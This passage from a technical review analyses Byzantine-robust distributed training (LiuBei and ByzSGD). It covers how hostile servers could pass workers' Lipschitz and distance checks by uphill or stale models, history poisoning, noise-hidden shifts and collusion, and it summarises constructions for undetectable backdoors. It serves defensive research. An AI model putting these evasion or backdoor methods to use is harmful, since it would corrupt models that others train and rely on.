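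Neither paper gives an overhead for this case, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that training under the reversed attack was slower with T = 1 than with larger values of T. Checking single models therefore still saved time compared with fetching all four in every step. A worker that banned the Byzantine server would save more time.

### Ten servers, and the 2022 version

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also ran a test with ten servers, declaring up to three Byzantine. All ten were honest, so the test measured only the overhead of being prepared for an attack. Declaring more servers Byzantine did not change the number of steps needed, but it made training slightly slower.

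The Lipschitz check may account for the extra time. With three declared Byzantine servers out of ten, its limit is the 70% quantile of past values. With none, the limit is the highest past value, so workers should reject fewer honest models.

The four-server and ten-server tests each use one server fewer than the minimum of 3f_ps + 2 in the ByzSGD paper's main text, but they meet the 3f_ps + 1 in its appendix.

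The journal *Distributed Computing* published a version of the ByzSGD paper in May 2022. El-Mhamdi and colleagues added an implementation in PyTorch, another widely used machine-learning framework. The abstract repeats the overheads from 2020, including the 32%, and gives no new results for the checks.

The strongest claim about the checks remains the 2019 LiuBei paper's statement that no bad model passed both. In the notes to the 2020 version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues announced that the LiuBei paper "will be retracted" because they had merged it into the new one, and they mentioned no error in the results.

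No independent group appears to have published a replication. Replication matters because Kardam, the source of the Lipschitz check, performed much worse in other researchers' experiments than in its designers' own. Later work on servers that send wrong models has largely turned to other methods. For example, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) and *PRoVeFL* (2026) both aim to make the aggregation verifiable.

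El Mhamdi and colleagues released LiuBei's source code in encrypted form and printed the passphrase in the paper. Anyone who still has a copy could find out which limit the Lipschitz check actually used and what the 25% figure measures.

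## The assumptions behind the checks and how to test them

El Mhamdi and colleagues ran LiuBei on a research testbed where they controlled every machine and chose the data, so several of its assumptions held by design. Anyone who runs the checks elsewhere has to test those assumptions. If one is false, workers may reject honest models or accept bad ones without noticing.

| Assumption | What relies on it | Test | Sign of failure |
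|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded delays | Both checks | Log reply times | Honest machines miss the time limit |
| Common start | Distance check, gather step | Compare hashes of the first model | The hashes differ |
| Correct f_w and f_ps | Both checks, MDA | No direct test | Workers keep rejecting more than f_ps servers |
| Low gradient noise | MDA, distance check | Compare the two halves of a mini-batch | Noise exceeds (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) gradient lengths |
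| Lipschitz gradient | Lipschitz check, interval T | Estimate the largest curvature | Curvature times learning rate exceeds 1/(3T) |
| Identically distributed data | MDA, distance check | Average each worker's gradients over many steps | The averages stay apart |
| Plain gradient steps | Both checks | Compare the model's change with the worker's gradient | The change is consistently too long or too short |

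### Delays, a common start and the declared numbers

LiuBei treats a machine that misses the time limit as crashed. With 20 workers and 4 servers, an ordinary step involves 80 gradient uploads and at least 20 model downloads. If one message in 10,000 is late, about 1% of steps have a late message. When a late gradient reaches some servers in time but not others, honest servers combine different gradients and their models drift apart, even though no machine is Byzantine. An operator can set the limit well above the slowest reply in the logs, but every real crash then causes a longer wait. El Mhamdi and colleagues write in their supplement that the limit need not be known, but a machine can't be programmed to stop waiting at a limit whose value is unknown.

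All machines build the first model from the same random seed. A seed gives identical numbers only if the machines run compatible software, so comparing cryptographic hashes of their initial models is safer than relying on the seed. If two servers start from different random models, the distance check may start rejecting one of them at the first step, and averaging their models at a gather step would probably produce a useless network.

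The declared numbers of Byzantine machines are the hardest assumption to test, because a Byzantine machine can behave correctly until it attacks. Operators can only estimate these numbers by considering who controls each machine. For example, an attacker with one stolen password could take over four servers in the same cloud account, so f_ps = 1 would be too low even if all four had behaved correctly until then. Declaring too many Byzantine machines also causes problems, because workers then reject more honest models and MDA tolerates less noise.

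### How noisy honest gradients may be

MDA needs honest gradients to agree reasonably well, because otherwise an attacker can hide among them. The variance condition makes this precise. If σ is the root-mean-square error of one worker's gradient, there must be a constant κ > 1 such that, at every step,

κ · 2f_w/(n_w − f_w) · σ ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖

The noise must therefore stay below (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) times the length of the true gradient. With 18 workers, this limit is 8.5 if one of them is Byzantine and 1.3 if five are. With 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, it is 0.75. The radius of the distance check relies on the same limit.

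El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the noise was too high to meet MDA's condition with five Byzantine workers among 18, even with mini-batches of 256. With one Byzantine worker, the condition held even with mini-batches of 32, and they name 128 as a typical size that is safe. Multi-Krum, a widely used alternative to MDA, would have needed noise below 0.08 gradient lengths with five Byzantine workers, and its condition failed at every batch size they tried.

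These results narrow down the noise. It falls with the square root of the batch size, so if it is below 8.5 at a batch size of 32, it is below about 3.0 at 256, where the results also showed it was above 1.3. To get it below 0.75, each of 20 workers would need between 770 and 4,100 examples per gradient. Even 770 would mean 15,400 images per step, a quarter of CIFAR-10.

The noise also limits how useful the distance check can be. At the highest permitted T, the gradient error that the check allows starts at (n_w − f_w)/(4f_w) gradient lengths, which is half the noise limit. Keeping this error below one gradient length therefore requires a noise limit below 2. With mini-batches of 100, one of the two sizes in the main ByzSGD experiments, the same scaling puts the noise above 2, so no choice of f_w both satisfies the variance condition and keeps the permitted error below one gradient length.

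These measurements cover only the first 100 steps, and the condition usually becomes harder to satisfy as the gradient shrinks. At the minimum, the condition can hold only if every mini-batch has zero gradient, as in a network that fits all its training examples perfectly.

Asynchronous ByzSGD doesn't use the checks, but its convergence theorem needs a much stronger assumption. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the true gradient at every honest server is always more than 9(n_w − f_w) times as long as the bound on the gradient error. With 20 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, the gradient must be more than 126 times as long as this bound, but the measured noise was longer than the gradient. The assumption also contradicts the theorem's conclusion that the gradient shrinks to zero. A more plausible reading is that training makes progress until the gradient falls to this level, which fits their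 remark that MDA converges only to a region around the optimum.

A worker can measure its own noise with little extra computation by splitting each mini-batch into halves with gradients g_a and g_b. Their average is the gradient it already sends. Over many steps, the mean of ‖g_a − g_b‖²/4 estimates σ², and the mean of the inner product ⟨g_a, g_b⟩ estimates the squared length of the true gradient, because the errors of the two halves are independent. If the first mean is 4 and the second is 1, the noise is twice as large as the true gradient, and with 20 workers MDA can tolerate at most three Byzantine ones.

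### Accuracy with hostile workers

The 8 Byzantine workers used *A little is enough*, an attack that hides small changes among noisy gradients, to lower the classifier's accuracy from 67% to about 40%. El Mhamdi and colleagues chose the most damaging change in each setting and attribute the drop in accuracy to the failed variance condition. The damage became clear when more than 20% of workers were Byzantine. Larger mini-batches made training more robust.

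The worker's checks offer no protection here, because they compare the model with what an honest server would plausibly send. Honest servers apply MDA correctly to misleading gradients, so they all send out similarly damaged models.

### Curvature has no fixed limit

Both papers assume one Lipschitz constant l for the whole loss, but the loss of even a tiny network can lack one, as θ⁴/4 does. Suppose a network multiplies its input of 1 by two weights, u and v, and should output 1. Its loss is (1 − uv)², and the curvature along u is 2v², which is 2 when v = 1, 200 when v = 10, and grows without bound as v increases.

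For larger networks, *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves a bound of the same kind. The change in the gradient is at most a factor times the distance between two models, but the factor depends on the size of the weights, so a constant exists only while the weights stay within known limits. The bound covers smooth networks, but many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at zero. The gradient can jump at a kink, so strictly speaking the gradients of these networks have no Lipschitz constant, although averaging over many examples hides most of the jumps.

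Researchers have proposed weaker conditions that let the curvature vary. One of them, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, limits the curvature to L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, show that this fails even for simple two-layer networks. They propose tying the curvature to the loss instead:

‖∇²L(θ)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(L(θ) − L*)

Here ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives, its norm is the largest curvature in any direction, and L* is the lowest possible loss. They prove this condition for several basic kinds of network, as long as the weights are balanced across layers or the loss penalises large weights.

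### Training at the edge of stability

The interval between gather steps must satisfy T ≤ 1/(3lη₁), so the longest allowed interval depends on how large l is in practice. Gradient descent on a bowl with curvature λ multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ in each step. In the small system, λ is 1, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.9. A learning rate of 2 gives −1, so the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, and a higher rate moves it further away with each step. The largest stable curvature is therefore 2/η.

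Neural networks tend to move toward this limit during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there while the loss keeps falling. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), this pattern holds across architectures, datasets and loss functions.

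If l is 2/η₁, the formula gives

T ≤ 1/(3 · 2/η₁ · η₁) = 1/6

If the sharpness reached the edge of stability, servers would need six gather steps per training step, which is impossible. Even T = 1 is safe only if the sharpness stays below a sixth of the edge, and the T = 333 used in the experiments is safe only if it stays below about a two-thousandth of the edge. The papers don't explain the choice of 333. A learning rate of 0.001 with l = 1 would give this number, which suggests that the value of l may have been assumed without being measured.

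Lowering the learning rate may not help for long, because the edge moves up to the new 2/η and the sharpness can follow it.

The precise 2/η result applies only when each gradient uses the whole dataset. With mini-batches, the sharpness settles lower. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a quantity they call Batch Sharpness hovers around 2/η whatever the batch size. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches. They observed this for several architectures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

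Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness. Noise makes the model bounce along the steepest direction, and the bouncing pushes it toward flatter regions. They derive a gap between 2/η and the sharpness of

ηβσ_u²/(4α)

where σ_u² is the variance of the noise along the steepest direction, α is the rate at which training raises the sharpness and β is the strength with which the bouncing lowers it. Their measurements on three kinds of network agree with the formula. LiuBei's servers average at least 12 of 20 gradients when f_w = 8, which cuts the noise variance roughly twelvefold. If α and β stay the same, the gap shrinks by the same factor, so distributed training should run closer to the edge than a single worker would.

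Some training runs never reach the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows the increase. A short run with a very low learning rate might therefore satisfy the formula.

A worker can estimate the sharpness by power iteration. It shifts the model slightly in a random direction, measures how the gradient on a fixed mini-batch changes, uses that change as the next direction and repeats. The direction approaches the one with the largest curvature, and the change per unit of distance approaches that curvature, which is the sharpness. Twenty repetitions every 333 steps would add about 6% to the worker's gradient computations. A mini-batch's sharpness is on average at least as high as that of the full loss, so the estimate tends to be too high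 rather than too low, which is the safer error.

If the estimate exceeds the limit, the proof no longer applies, but training may still work. The derivation considers the steepest direction and the worst possible Byzantine workers. Without an attack, T made almost no difference to progress per step.

The consequences are worse for the distance check. At the edge of stability, moving a model one step length in the steepest direction can change its gradient by two gradient lengths. The check would then need a radius of less than half a step length to guarantee an error below one gradient length, but LiuBei's radius with f_w = 8 is at least 375 step lengths.

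### How changing curvature affects the Lipschitz check

Alimisis and colleagues measured almost the same quantity as the worker's k. They divided the change in the gradient between two consecutive steps by the distance moved, computing each gradient on a fresh mini-batch. For language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, this ratio fell roughly in proportion to the loss early in training. It followed a similar pattern for two image classifiers. The ratio reflects mini-batch noise as well as curvature, so it is imperfect evidence about smoothness, but a worker's k includes the same noise.

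A falling k supports the explanation suggested earlier for why LiuBei's workers rejected only 1% of honest models in their first 500 steps. It also suggests the rate would not stay so low. When Alimisis and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model further with higher learning rates, the curvature fell only during the first 20% or so of the total reduction in loss, then rose until it reached the edge of stability. Once k rises above most of its past values, a worker that uses LiuBei's quantile rejects most honest models.

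A worker could instead fit H₀ and H₁ to its past losses and values of k, and use the result as its limit. It should calculate the limit from the loss of its old model, since a bad received model with a high loss would otherwise raise the limit it is checked against. However, this limit would work only in the early phase of training, because later the loss falls while the curvature rises.

### Workers whose data differ

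The assumption of identically distributed data fails most often in federated learning. Suppose 12 of the 20 workers in the small system have data that pull the parameter toward 0, and the other 8 have data that pull it toward 2. At θ = 1, the first group's gradients are all 1 and the second group's are all −1. With f_w = 8, MDA keeps the first group's 12 identical gradients and discards the other 8. Training therefore ends at 0 instead of 0.8, where the average loss is lowest, even though no machine is Byzantine.

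The checks do not detect the problem. A worker in the second group has a local estimate of 1.1 and receives 0.9. The distance is two step lengths, within the radius of about four, and k is 1 as usual, so the worker accepts every model even though the servers discard all its gradients.

Larger mini-batches do not restore the variance condition here, because averaging over more examples removes the noise within each worker's data but not the difference between the groups. At 0.8, the gradients of the two groups are 0.8 and −1.2, and their average is zero, so the differences between workers are infinitely large relative to the true gradient.

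A server can test whether workers' data differ by averaging each worker's gradients over many steps. A worker can compare its own average gradient with the average change in the received model, divided by the learning rate. If the gap doesn't shrink with more steps, either the worker's data differ from the others' or the servers aren't using its gradients, but the worker can't tell which.

There is no evidence on how the checks perform when workers' data differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list such data among their open questions, in connection with training without servers. The closest result is that Fed-MS was less accurate when clients' data differed more. But Fed-MS trims the servers' models instead of checking them, and uneven data can also hurt federated training without a defence.

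### Absences and local training

A client that skips rounds compares the received model with an old one. In the small system, suppose a client computes its gradient at θ = 1 and returns ten updates later, when an honest server sends θ = 0.349. The gradient has changed by 0.651, so k is 6.5 and the client rejects the model. Dividing k by the number of updates since the last exchange lowers it to 0.65, and the client accepts the model. The client should use its own clock to work out the number of updates, because a hostile server could exaggerate it.

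The distance check is less sensitive to absences. With LiuBei's settings and f_w = 8, the radius is at least 375 step lengths, enough to cover roughly 375 missed updates if the steps stay the same length. Absences therefore only loosen the thresholds, except for a phone that takes part only once and has no earlier model to compare.

When workers take several local steps per round, a worker's natural estimate is its own model after local training, and the distance that model moved during training replaces the step length. This works well when the data are identically distributed. But in the earlier example, where half the workers pull toward 0 and half toward 2, the worker estimates 0.04 and an honest server returns 1. A radius wide enough to accept the honest server's model also accepts one that the server never updated.

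Local steps also give honest models more time to drift apart. If the formula for T also applies here, taking 30 local steps per round would reduce a limit of 333 rounds to about 11.

### Momentum and Adam at the server

The local estimate assumes that the server subtracts the learning rate times the combined gradient. Many servers use momentum instead, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to the new one. With β = 0.9 and steady gradients, updates become ten times as long as plain steps, so an honest model lies nine step lengths from the worker's estimate. A worker that knows β can correct this from its last two models, as long as the learning rate is constant:

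θ_local = θ_t + β(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) − η g_t

The correction requires the worker to have received both models, and one bad model now distorts two estimates in a row.

Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, breaks the local estimate. In Adam's first step, every parameter moves by about η, however small its gradient. CifarNet has 1.76 million parameters, so the whole model moves a distance of about 1,325η. If the worker's gradient has length 1, its own step length is η, and the honest model is about 1,325 step lengths away. With f_w = 8, LiuBei's radius never exceeds 1,039, so the worker rejects every honest server.

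The server could send its running averages along with the model, but that would triple the download. With the usual settings and no weight decay, Adam cannot move any parameter by more than about seven times the learning rate in one step, so the worker can run a simpler check using only two consecutive models. This check catches large changes to a few parameters but allows small changes to all of them.

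The formula for T also needs a different curvature with these optimizers. *The Road Taken* (2026) notes that existing accounts of the edge of stability multiply the learning rate by a sharpness and, if the optimizer has memory, by a gain from momentum. For an optimizer like Adam, the sharpness has to include the optimizer's rescaling of the parameters, so the curvature of the loss alone isn't enough.

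### Compression and secure aggregation

Compressing uploads mostly loosens the thresholds. The worker knows what it sent and can base its estimate on the compressed gradient. But if each worker sends only its largest coordinates, different workers may choose different ones. Two compressed gradients of equal length that share no nonzero coordinates are about 1.4 times that length apart, however similar they were before compression. The variance condition then becomes harder to satisfy, and the gradients MDA selects from agree less.

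Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the workers' updates to the server. The local estimate still works if all workers are honest, because the server can average the updates and take an ordinary step. But the server can't run MDA, which needs individual gradients, and the radius of the distance check is no longer justified. With plain averaging, a single Byzantine worker can again spoil an honest server's model. A worker that correctly rejects this model would be wrong to suspect the server.

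## How a server that knows the checks can pass them

The Byzantine server in the published experiments used fixed attacks, such as reversing the model. An adaptive server knows both checks and chooses its models to pass them. The adversary that El Mhamdi and colleagues assume sees the training data and the workers' gradients, so it can compute k and the distance before it replies. Only the worker's next mini-batch is hard to predict. Neither the LiuBei paper nor the ByzSGD paper analyzes such an attack, so the examples and estimates here are original unless they cite a source.

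### A model one step uphill

In the small system with T = 3, the uphill model 1.1 passes both checks. Its k is 1, the same as the honest model's, and it is 0.2 from the local estimate, within the radius of 0.41. El Mhamdi and colleagues, however, write that the Lipschitz check catches such models.

The same thing happens with other losses, because a short step uphill changes the gradient by about as much as an equally long step downhill. The two steps give different values of k only if the curvature differs between them. For the loss θ⁴/4 at θ = 1, k is 2.71 for the honest model and 3.31 for the uphill one. A worker could use that difference to detect the uphill step only if its gradients had very little noise.

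Still, the attack does limited harm because a worker passes on only its gradient. The gradient at 1.1 is 1.1, which moves the servers downhill. If all workers are honest, about 15 of the 20 send 0.9, and MDA averages 12 of those and discards the rest.

The server can do more by trapping workers, since a worker that accepts an uphill model may then reject every honest one. With T = 333 and a learning rate of 0.001, suppose the server sends each trapped worker a model 0.1% further uphill in every step. Every worker has a turn with the Byzantine server within four steps, so all 20 can be trapped. By the next gather step, their models have risen to about 1.39. But their gradients have grown too, so the honest servers reach about 0.6 instead of 0.72, which means the attack has sped up training.

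The Lipschitz check is what keeps the damage small here. If K is the worker's limit, any model it accepts satisfies

‖g_{t+1} − g_t‖ ≤ K η_t ‖g_t‖

With exact gradients, K = l and the highest permitted T, the gradient can change by at most 1/(3T) of its length per step. Over a whole interval, the total change is at most 0.40 gradient lengths, which is too little to reverse the gradient. The check therefore protects workers in a noise-free system by limiting all changes in the gradient, though it does not specifically detect uphill models.

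Noise from real mini-batches removes most of this protection. If the noise is half as long as the gradient, K is around 0.7/η, and the inequality allows a change 0.7 times as long as the gradient in a single step.

### Old models and trapped workers

The worst case that El Mhamdi and colleagues consider is a server whose models always pass both checks but hardly advance training. The simplest such model is the worker's own last model, which both checks accept when gradients are exact.

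A gradient that is one step old is nearly as useful as a fresh one, so the danger is again that the worker gets trapped. With a learning rate of 0.001, a worker that receives θ = 1 twice in a row receives θ = 0.998 from the honest servers in the next step. This gives k = 2, above the worker's limit of 1, so it rejects them all and returns to the Byzantine server, which sends 1 again. All 20 workers could then spend the rest of the interval computing gradients at the same old model.

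Even this doesn't stop training if the servers chose T correctly. Following the same gradient for T steps moves a server by at most ‖g‖/(3l), well below the 2‖g‖/l limit for a stable single step of gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. In the example, the honest servers end the interval at 0.67 instead of 0.72.

A step along the frozen gradient overshoots far enough to increase the error only if the true curvature is more than six times the value used to set T. This is plausible for neural networks. At the edge of stability, where the curvature is 2/η, 333 steps along a frozen gradient would multiply the error in the steepest direction by 665.

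Mini-batch noise makes this trap much weaker, because k reflects mostly noise and an honest model looks normal even after an old one. But the noise also lets the server use older models. With f_w = 8, the radius is at least 375 step lengths, which covers models from several hundred steps back. So in every step, a quarter of the workers could be using the model from the last gather step.

A worker can escape any of these traps with the rule suggested earlier, which is to fetch and combine all models as soon as more than f_ps have failed in one step.

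### Distorting the stored history

The Lipschitz check sets its limit from past values of k, which an adaptive server can influence. An accepted bad model can affect two entries in the list of past values, which may be why the LiuBei paper states that f_ps Byzantine servers can fill 2f_ps positions. For example, if a server resends the old model, that model's k is 0, and the next honest model's k is about 2 because it is two steps ahead of the worker. With one Byzantine server in four, a quarter of the entries would be too low and another quarter too high.

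A trapped worker's list deteriorates faster. Suppose the list holds 100 honest values of 1 and the worker stores only values from models it accepts. After 300 resent models, three quarters of the entries are 0, so the limit is also 0. These 300 steps fit within one 333-step interval between gather steps. The next gather step gives the worker a good model again, but honest models still have a k of 1, which is now above the limit, so the worker rejects them. From then on, it accepts only models that leave its gradient unchanged.

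Storing rejected values as well causes the opposite problem, because the check then lets through far larger changes than before. While the worker is trapped, the values of k for the honest models it rejects climb from 2 to about 330. Storing them raises the limit from 1 to roughly 180 by the end of the interval.

A sliding window would fix outdated limits, but it would also make this attack faster. With a window of 100 accepted values, 75 resent models are enough to bring the limit to 0. Keeping a separate list for each server and taking the median of their limits would be safer, because a Byzantine server could then write directly to only one list. It could still raise the values of whichever honest server comes next.

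### A shorter interval or a different order

Every trap ends at the next gather step, so the most direct defence is to gather more often. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a larger T, the interval between gather steps, makes it easier for a Byzantine server to trick workers. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of a shorter interval with 20 workers, f_w = 8, four servers and lη = 0.001. The last column assumes that workers reject every model from the one Byzantine server.

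| T | Radius, in step lengths | Permitted gradient error, in gradient lengths | Models downloaded per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 375 to 1,039 | 0.38 to 1.04 | 1.26 |
| 33 | 38 to 102 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 12 to 30 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1.53 |
| 1 | no checks | no checks | 4 |

Reducing T from 333 to 10 makes the permitted error about 30 times smaller and increases downloads by about a fifth. Uphill and old models still pass, but they can do much less harm before the next gather step. If the true l is ten times the assumed value, the errors at T = 10 are 0.1 to 0.3 gradient lengths, which is still tolerable.

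Changing the order in which workers visit servers is less clearly an improvement. LiuBei's fixed order lets a Byzantine server predict exactly when each worker will visit. Workers could prevent this by choosing a server at random in every step, which was suggested earlier as a way to spread false alarms.

But it would also let a worker contact the Byzantine server twice in a row, which the fixed order prevents as long as no honest model fails. One accepted model from that server can leave the worker about one radius away from the honest servers, and the next honest model will usually still pass the distance check. Two in a row can take the worker almost two radii away, where honest models fail the check. A worker could avoid this by drawing a new random order for each round of four servers and never contacting the same server twice in a row.

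### Small shifts hidden in the noise

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how much an attacker can achieve while staying within the normal spread of honest values. Their attack comes from workers. If m of n workers are corrupt, the attacker first calculates how many honest workers it needs on its side for a majority:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

The attacker then finds the largest shift z, in standard deviations, that leaves about s honest workers further from the mean. Every corrupt worker sends the mean plus z standard deviations for each parameter. With 24 corrupt workers out of 50, s is 2 and z is 1.75. The attacker doesn't need to see honest gradients, because it can estimate the mean and standard deviation from its own workers' data.

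The attack works against distance-based rules because a shift of one standard deviation in every parameter is about as large as the error in a typical honest gradient. Honest errors point in different directions and largely cancel when a server averages them, but the corrupt workers' errors all point the same way and add up. Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of workers was enough to degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. They also report that the attack could make models respond to a hidden trigger without lowering their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

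The original attack's formula may explain the odd factor of 1.035 in LiuBei's server tests. For 20 workers, 8 of them corrupt, s is 3 and z is about 1.036. LiuBei may have used z, a number of standard deviations, as a multiplier for the weights. If so, the test barely resembled the original attack, which adapts to the spread of honest values.

A server could hide a shift in the worker's mini-batch noise instead. The total change in the gradient combines this shift with the noise of two mini-batches, and in a model with many parameters the two are nearly perpendicular, so their squares add. If the worker's limit is 5% above the typical honest k, the shift can be as long as

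√(1.05² − 1) · √2 σ ≈ 0.45σ

The measured noise was more than 1.3 times as long as the true gradient, so the Lipschitz check would miss a shift of about 0.6 gradient lengths. With f_w = 8 and T = 333, the distance check also allows a shift of this size starting roughly 110 steps after a gather step. A quarter of the workers could then send gradients that are 60% too short. If servers averaged all gradients, training would slow by about 15%.

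*Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that a robust rule may guarantee a result close to the true gradient, but a step lowers the loss only if the inner product of the two is positive. Suppose three honest gradients are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the true gradient is 0.1, and two attackers send −1. The median is −0.3, which is as close to the true gradient as the honest value 0.5 but has the opposite sign. LiuBei's distance check has the same weakness because it limits how far away a model is, not what its gradient does.

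### When bad servers and workers cooperate

Both papers let one adversary control the Byzantine servers and workers together, but their tests of Byzantine servers seem to have included no Byzantine workers. An adversary that controls both is considerably stronger than one that controls only servers or only workers.

If 8 of 20 workers are Byzantine, 12 are honest. One server in four is also Byzantine, so about 3 honest workers start with it in each step. If its model passes the checks, 11 of the 20 gradients come from workers that are either Byzantine or misled. The formula of Baruch and colleagues also gives 3 as the number of honest workers the attacker needs for a majority. Their attack relies on chance to supply these workers, but a hostile server can supply them directly.

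MDA averages the 12 gradients that lie closest together, so an attacker with 11 is one short. But the honest workers choose their starting servers at random, and there is only a 2% chance that exactly 3 start at each of the four. Otherwise, 4 or more honest workers start at the same server, and that group reaches the Byzantine server once every four steps. If gradients are exact, the 4 misled workers all compute the same gradient, and the 8 Byzantine workers can copy it. MDA then averages these 12 identical vectors and discards the rest.

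The misled workers still compute real gradients at a model that passed both checks, which limits the damage. In the small system, the attack only changes the combined gradient from 0.9 to 1.1. But with T = 333 and f_w = 8, the distance check cannot rule out a reversed gradient near the end of an interval, and noise weakens the Lipschitz check.

A cautious operator should therefore count misled workers as Byzantine. If a fraction q of the servers is Byzantine, bad and misled workers stay in the minority on average only if the Byzantine share of workers is below

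(1/2 − q) / (1 − q)

For q = 1/4 this is one third, whereas LiuBei allows almost half. With 20 workers, at most 5 or 6 can be Byzantine instead of 9, and even then some steps will exceed the limit by chance. Combining the models of all servers in every step avoids the problem, because a Byzantine server then has little influence on any worker's model.

### Biases that only memory reveals

A small bias is hard to see in one step but can add up over many. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this defeats any rule that doesn't keep track of which worker sent what. If a share δ of the workers is Byzantine and the gradient noise has variance σ², there are strongly convex problems on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount on the order of

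δσ²/μ

where μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. The flatter the bowl, the larger the error, and more training doesn't remove it. MDA uses only the current step's gradients, so the result covers it too.

The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for t steps, or about 41 for 10,000 steps, so it doesn't strictly apply to long runs with 8. But Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10, and all the memoryless rules they tried lost significant accuracy.

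Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. With a typical weight of 0.9 on the past, averaging reduces the noise to about 23% of its original length, so a constant bias stands out. They prove that this works with any robust rule that meets their definition.

The proof assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no algorithm can converge if a different group may be Byzantine in each round. A hostile server nearly creates this situation by misleading different honest workers in turn. Momentum doesn't help much against it, because each honest worker's average would contain about a quarter of the server's shift, and comparing honest workers can't reveal a bias they all share.

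Workers know which server sent each model, and the same server is Byzantine throughout. A worker could therefore average the gap between the received model and its local estimate separately for each server. In 333 steps, a worker visits each of four servers about 83 times, so averaging reduces the noise about ninefold. If honest gaps are typically one step length, a constant shift of one step length would stand out in the average, even though the distance check allows shifts of hundreds of step lengths.

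This would require the worker to store one model-sized vector per server. The worker should also visit servers in a random order, because a bad model distorts the gap measured at the next server. An attacker could escape detection by varying the direction of its shifts, but such shifts also tend to cancel out in training. Neither LiuBei nor ByzSGD keeps such averages, and nobody appears to have tested the idea on them.

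### Testing direction and loss

The direction test described earlier, which rejects a model if the dot product of its gradient and the model's change is positive, would catch the uphill model. It should also be less sensitive to noise than the Lipschitz check, because only the part of the noise along the model's change affects it. If the noise spreads evenly over 100 directions, that part is a tenth of the noise's total length. Real noise may be more concentrated, so the test could still reject many honest models, just as the similar test by Xie and colleagues rejected many honest gradients.

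An adaptive server can respond by resending the old model, which gives a product of zero. The worker can then require the product to be clearly negative, for example at least half as large in magnitude as its recent typical value. If the loss is convex, only models that lower the loss on the worker's mini-batch can pass this check. Neural network losses are not convex, so the server may also be able to pass with models that don't lower it.

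A worker that measures a model's loss on held-out data catches models that perform badly, but misses models that perform well and have the wrong gradient for the honest servers. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, doesn't change its output for any input, so the loss stays the same. But the swap also exchanges the two units' gradients. If the gradient for two corresponding weights is (1, −1) at the honest model, it is (−1, 1) at the swapped one, and an honest server that applies this gradient moves both weights the wrong way.

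The distance check limits this trick because a server can swap only units whose weights are similar enough to stay within the radius. Under the Lipschitz assumption, such units also have similar gradients. The loss test is therefore useful alongside the distance check, but would be a poor replacement for it.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a hidden signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can later sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the requested amount.

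The first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The company adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and overrides the output if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so tests on held-out data don't reveal the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

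Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker. The second construction prevents this for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through cosines with random weights and trains only the final layer. The attacker follows the training algorithm exactly but draws the random weights from a special distribution. Adding a secret vector to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell these weights from truly random ones, even given the training data, unless it can solve lattice problems believed to be hard. They prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

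So a worker cannot prove a model free of backdoors by examining it, however good its tests are. The distance check can still help, because the theorems concern a trainer who hands over a finished classifier, whereas a worker knows the previous model and roughly how far one update should move it. The worker also knows the agreed architecture, so it would notice an added signature checker. The theorems don't establish whether a server can build up an undetectable backdoor through many small, plausible updates.

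The start of training needs more care, because the second construction tampers only with randomness. If a single server sends out the initial weights, it could plant a backdoor before any check runs. LiuBei's machines generate the weights from a shared seed, so an attacker can only search for a favourable seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several machines, at least one of them honest, could generate the randomness together.

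Later training may not remove a planted backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its gradient is zero for every loss and further training leaves it unchanged. A worker could notice both the extra layer and the zero gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well the backdoors hidden in random weights survive gradient descent.

Whoever uses the final model can also weaken backdoors without finding them, by averaging its outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises hidden signals much smaller than the alterations. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger signal, and making the alterations larger in response reduces the model's accuracy.

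### What the convergence proofs cover

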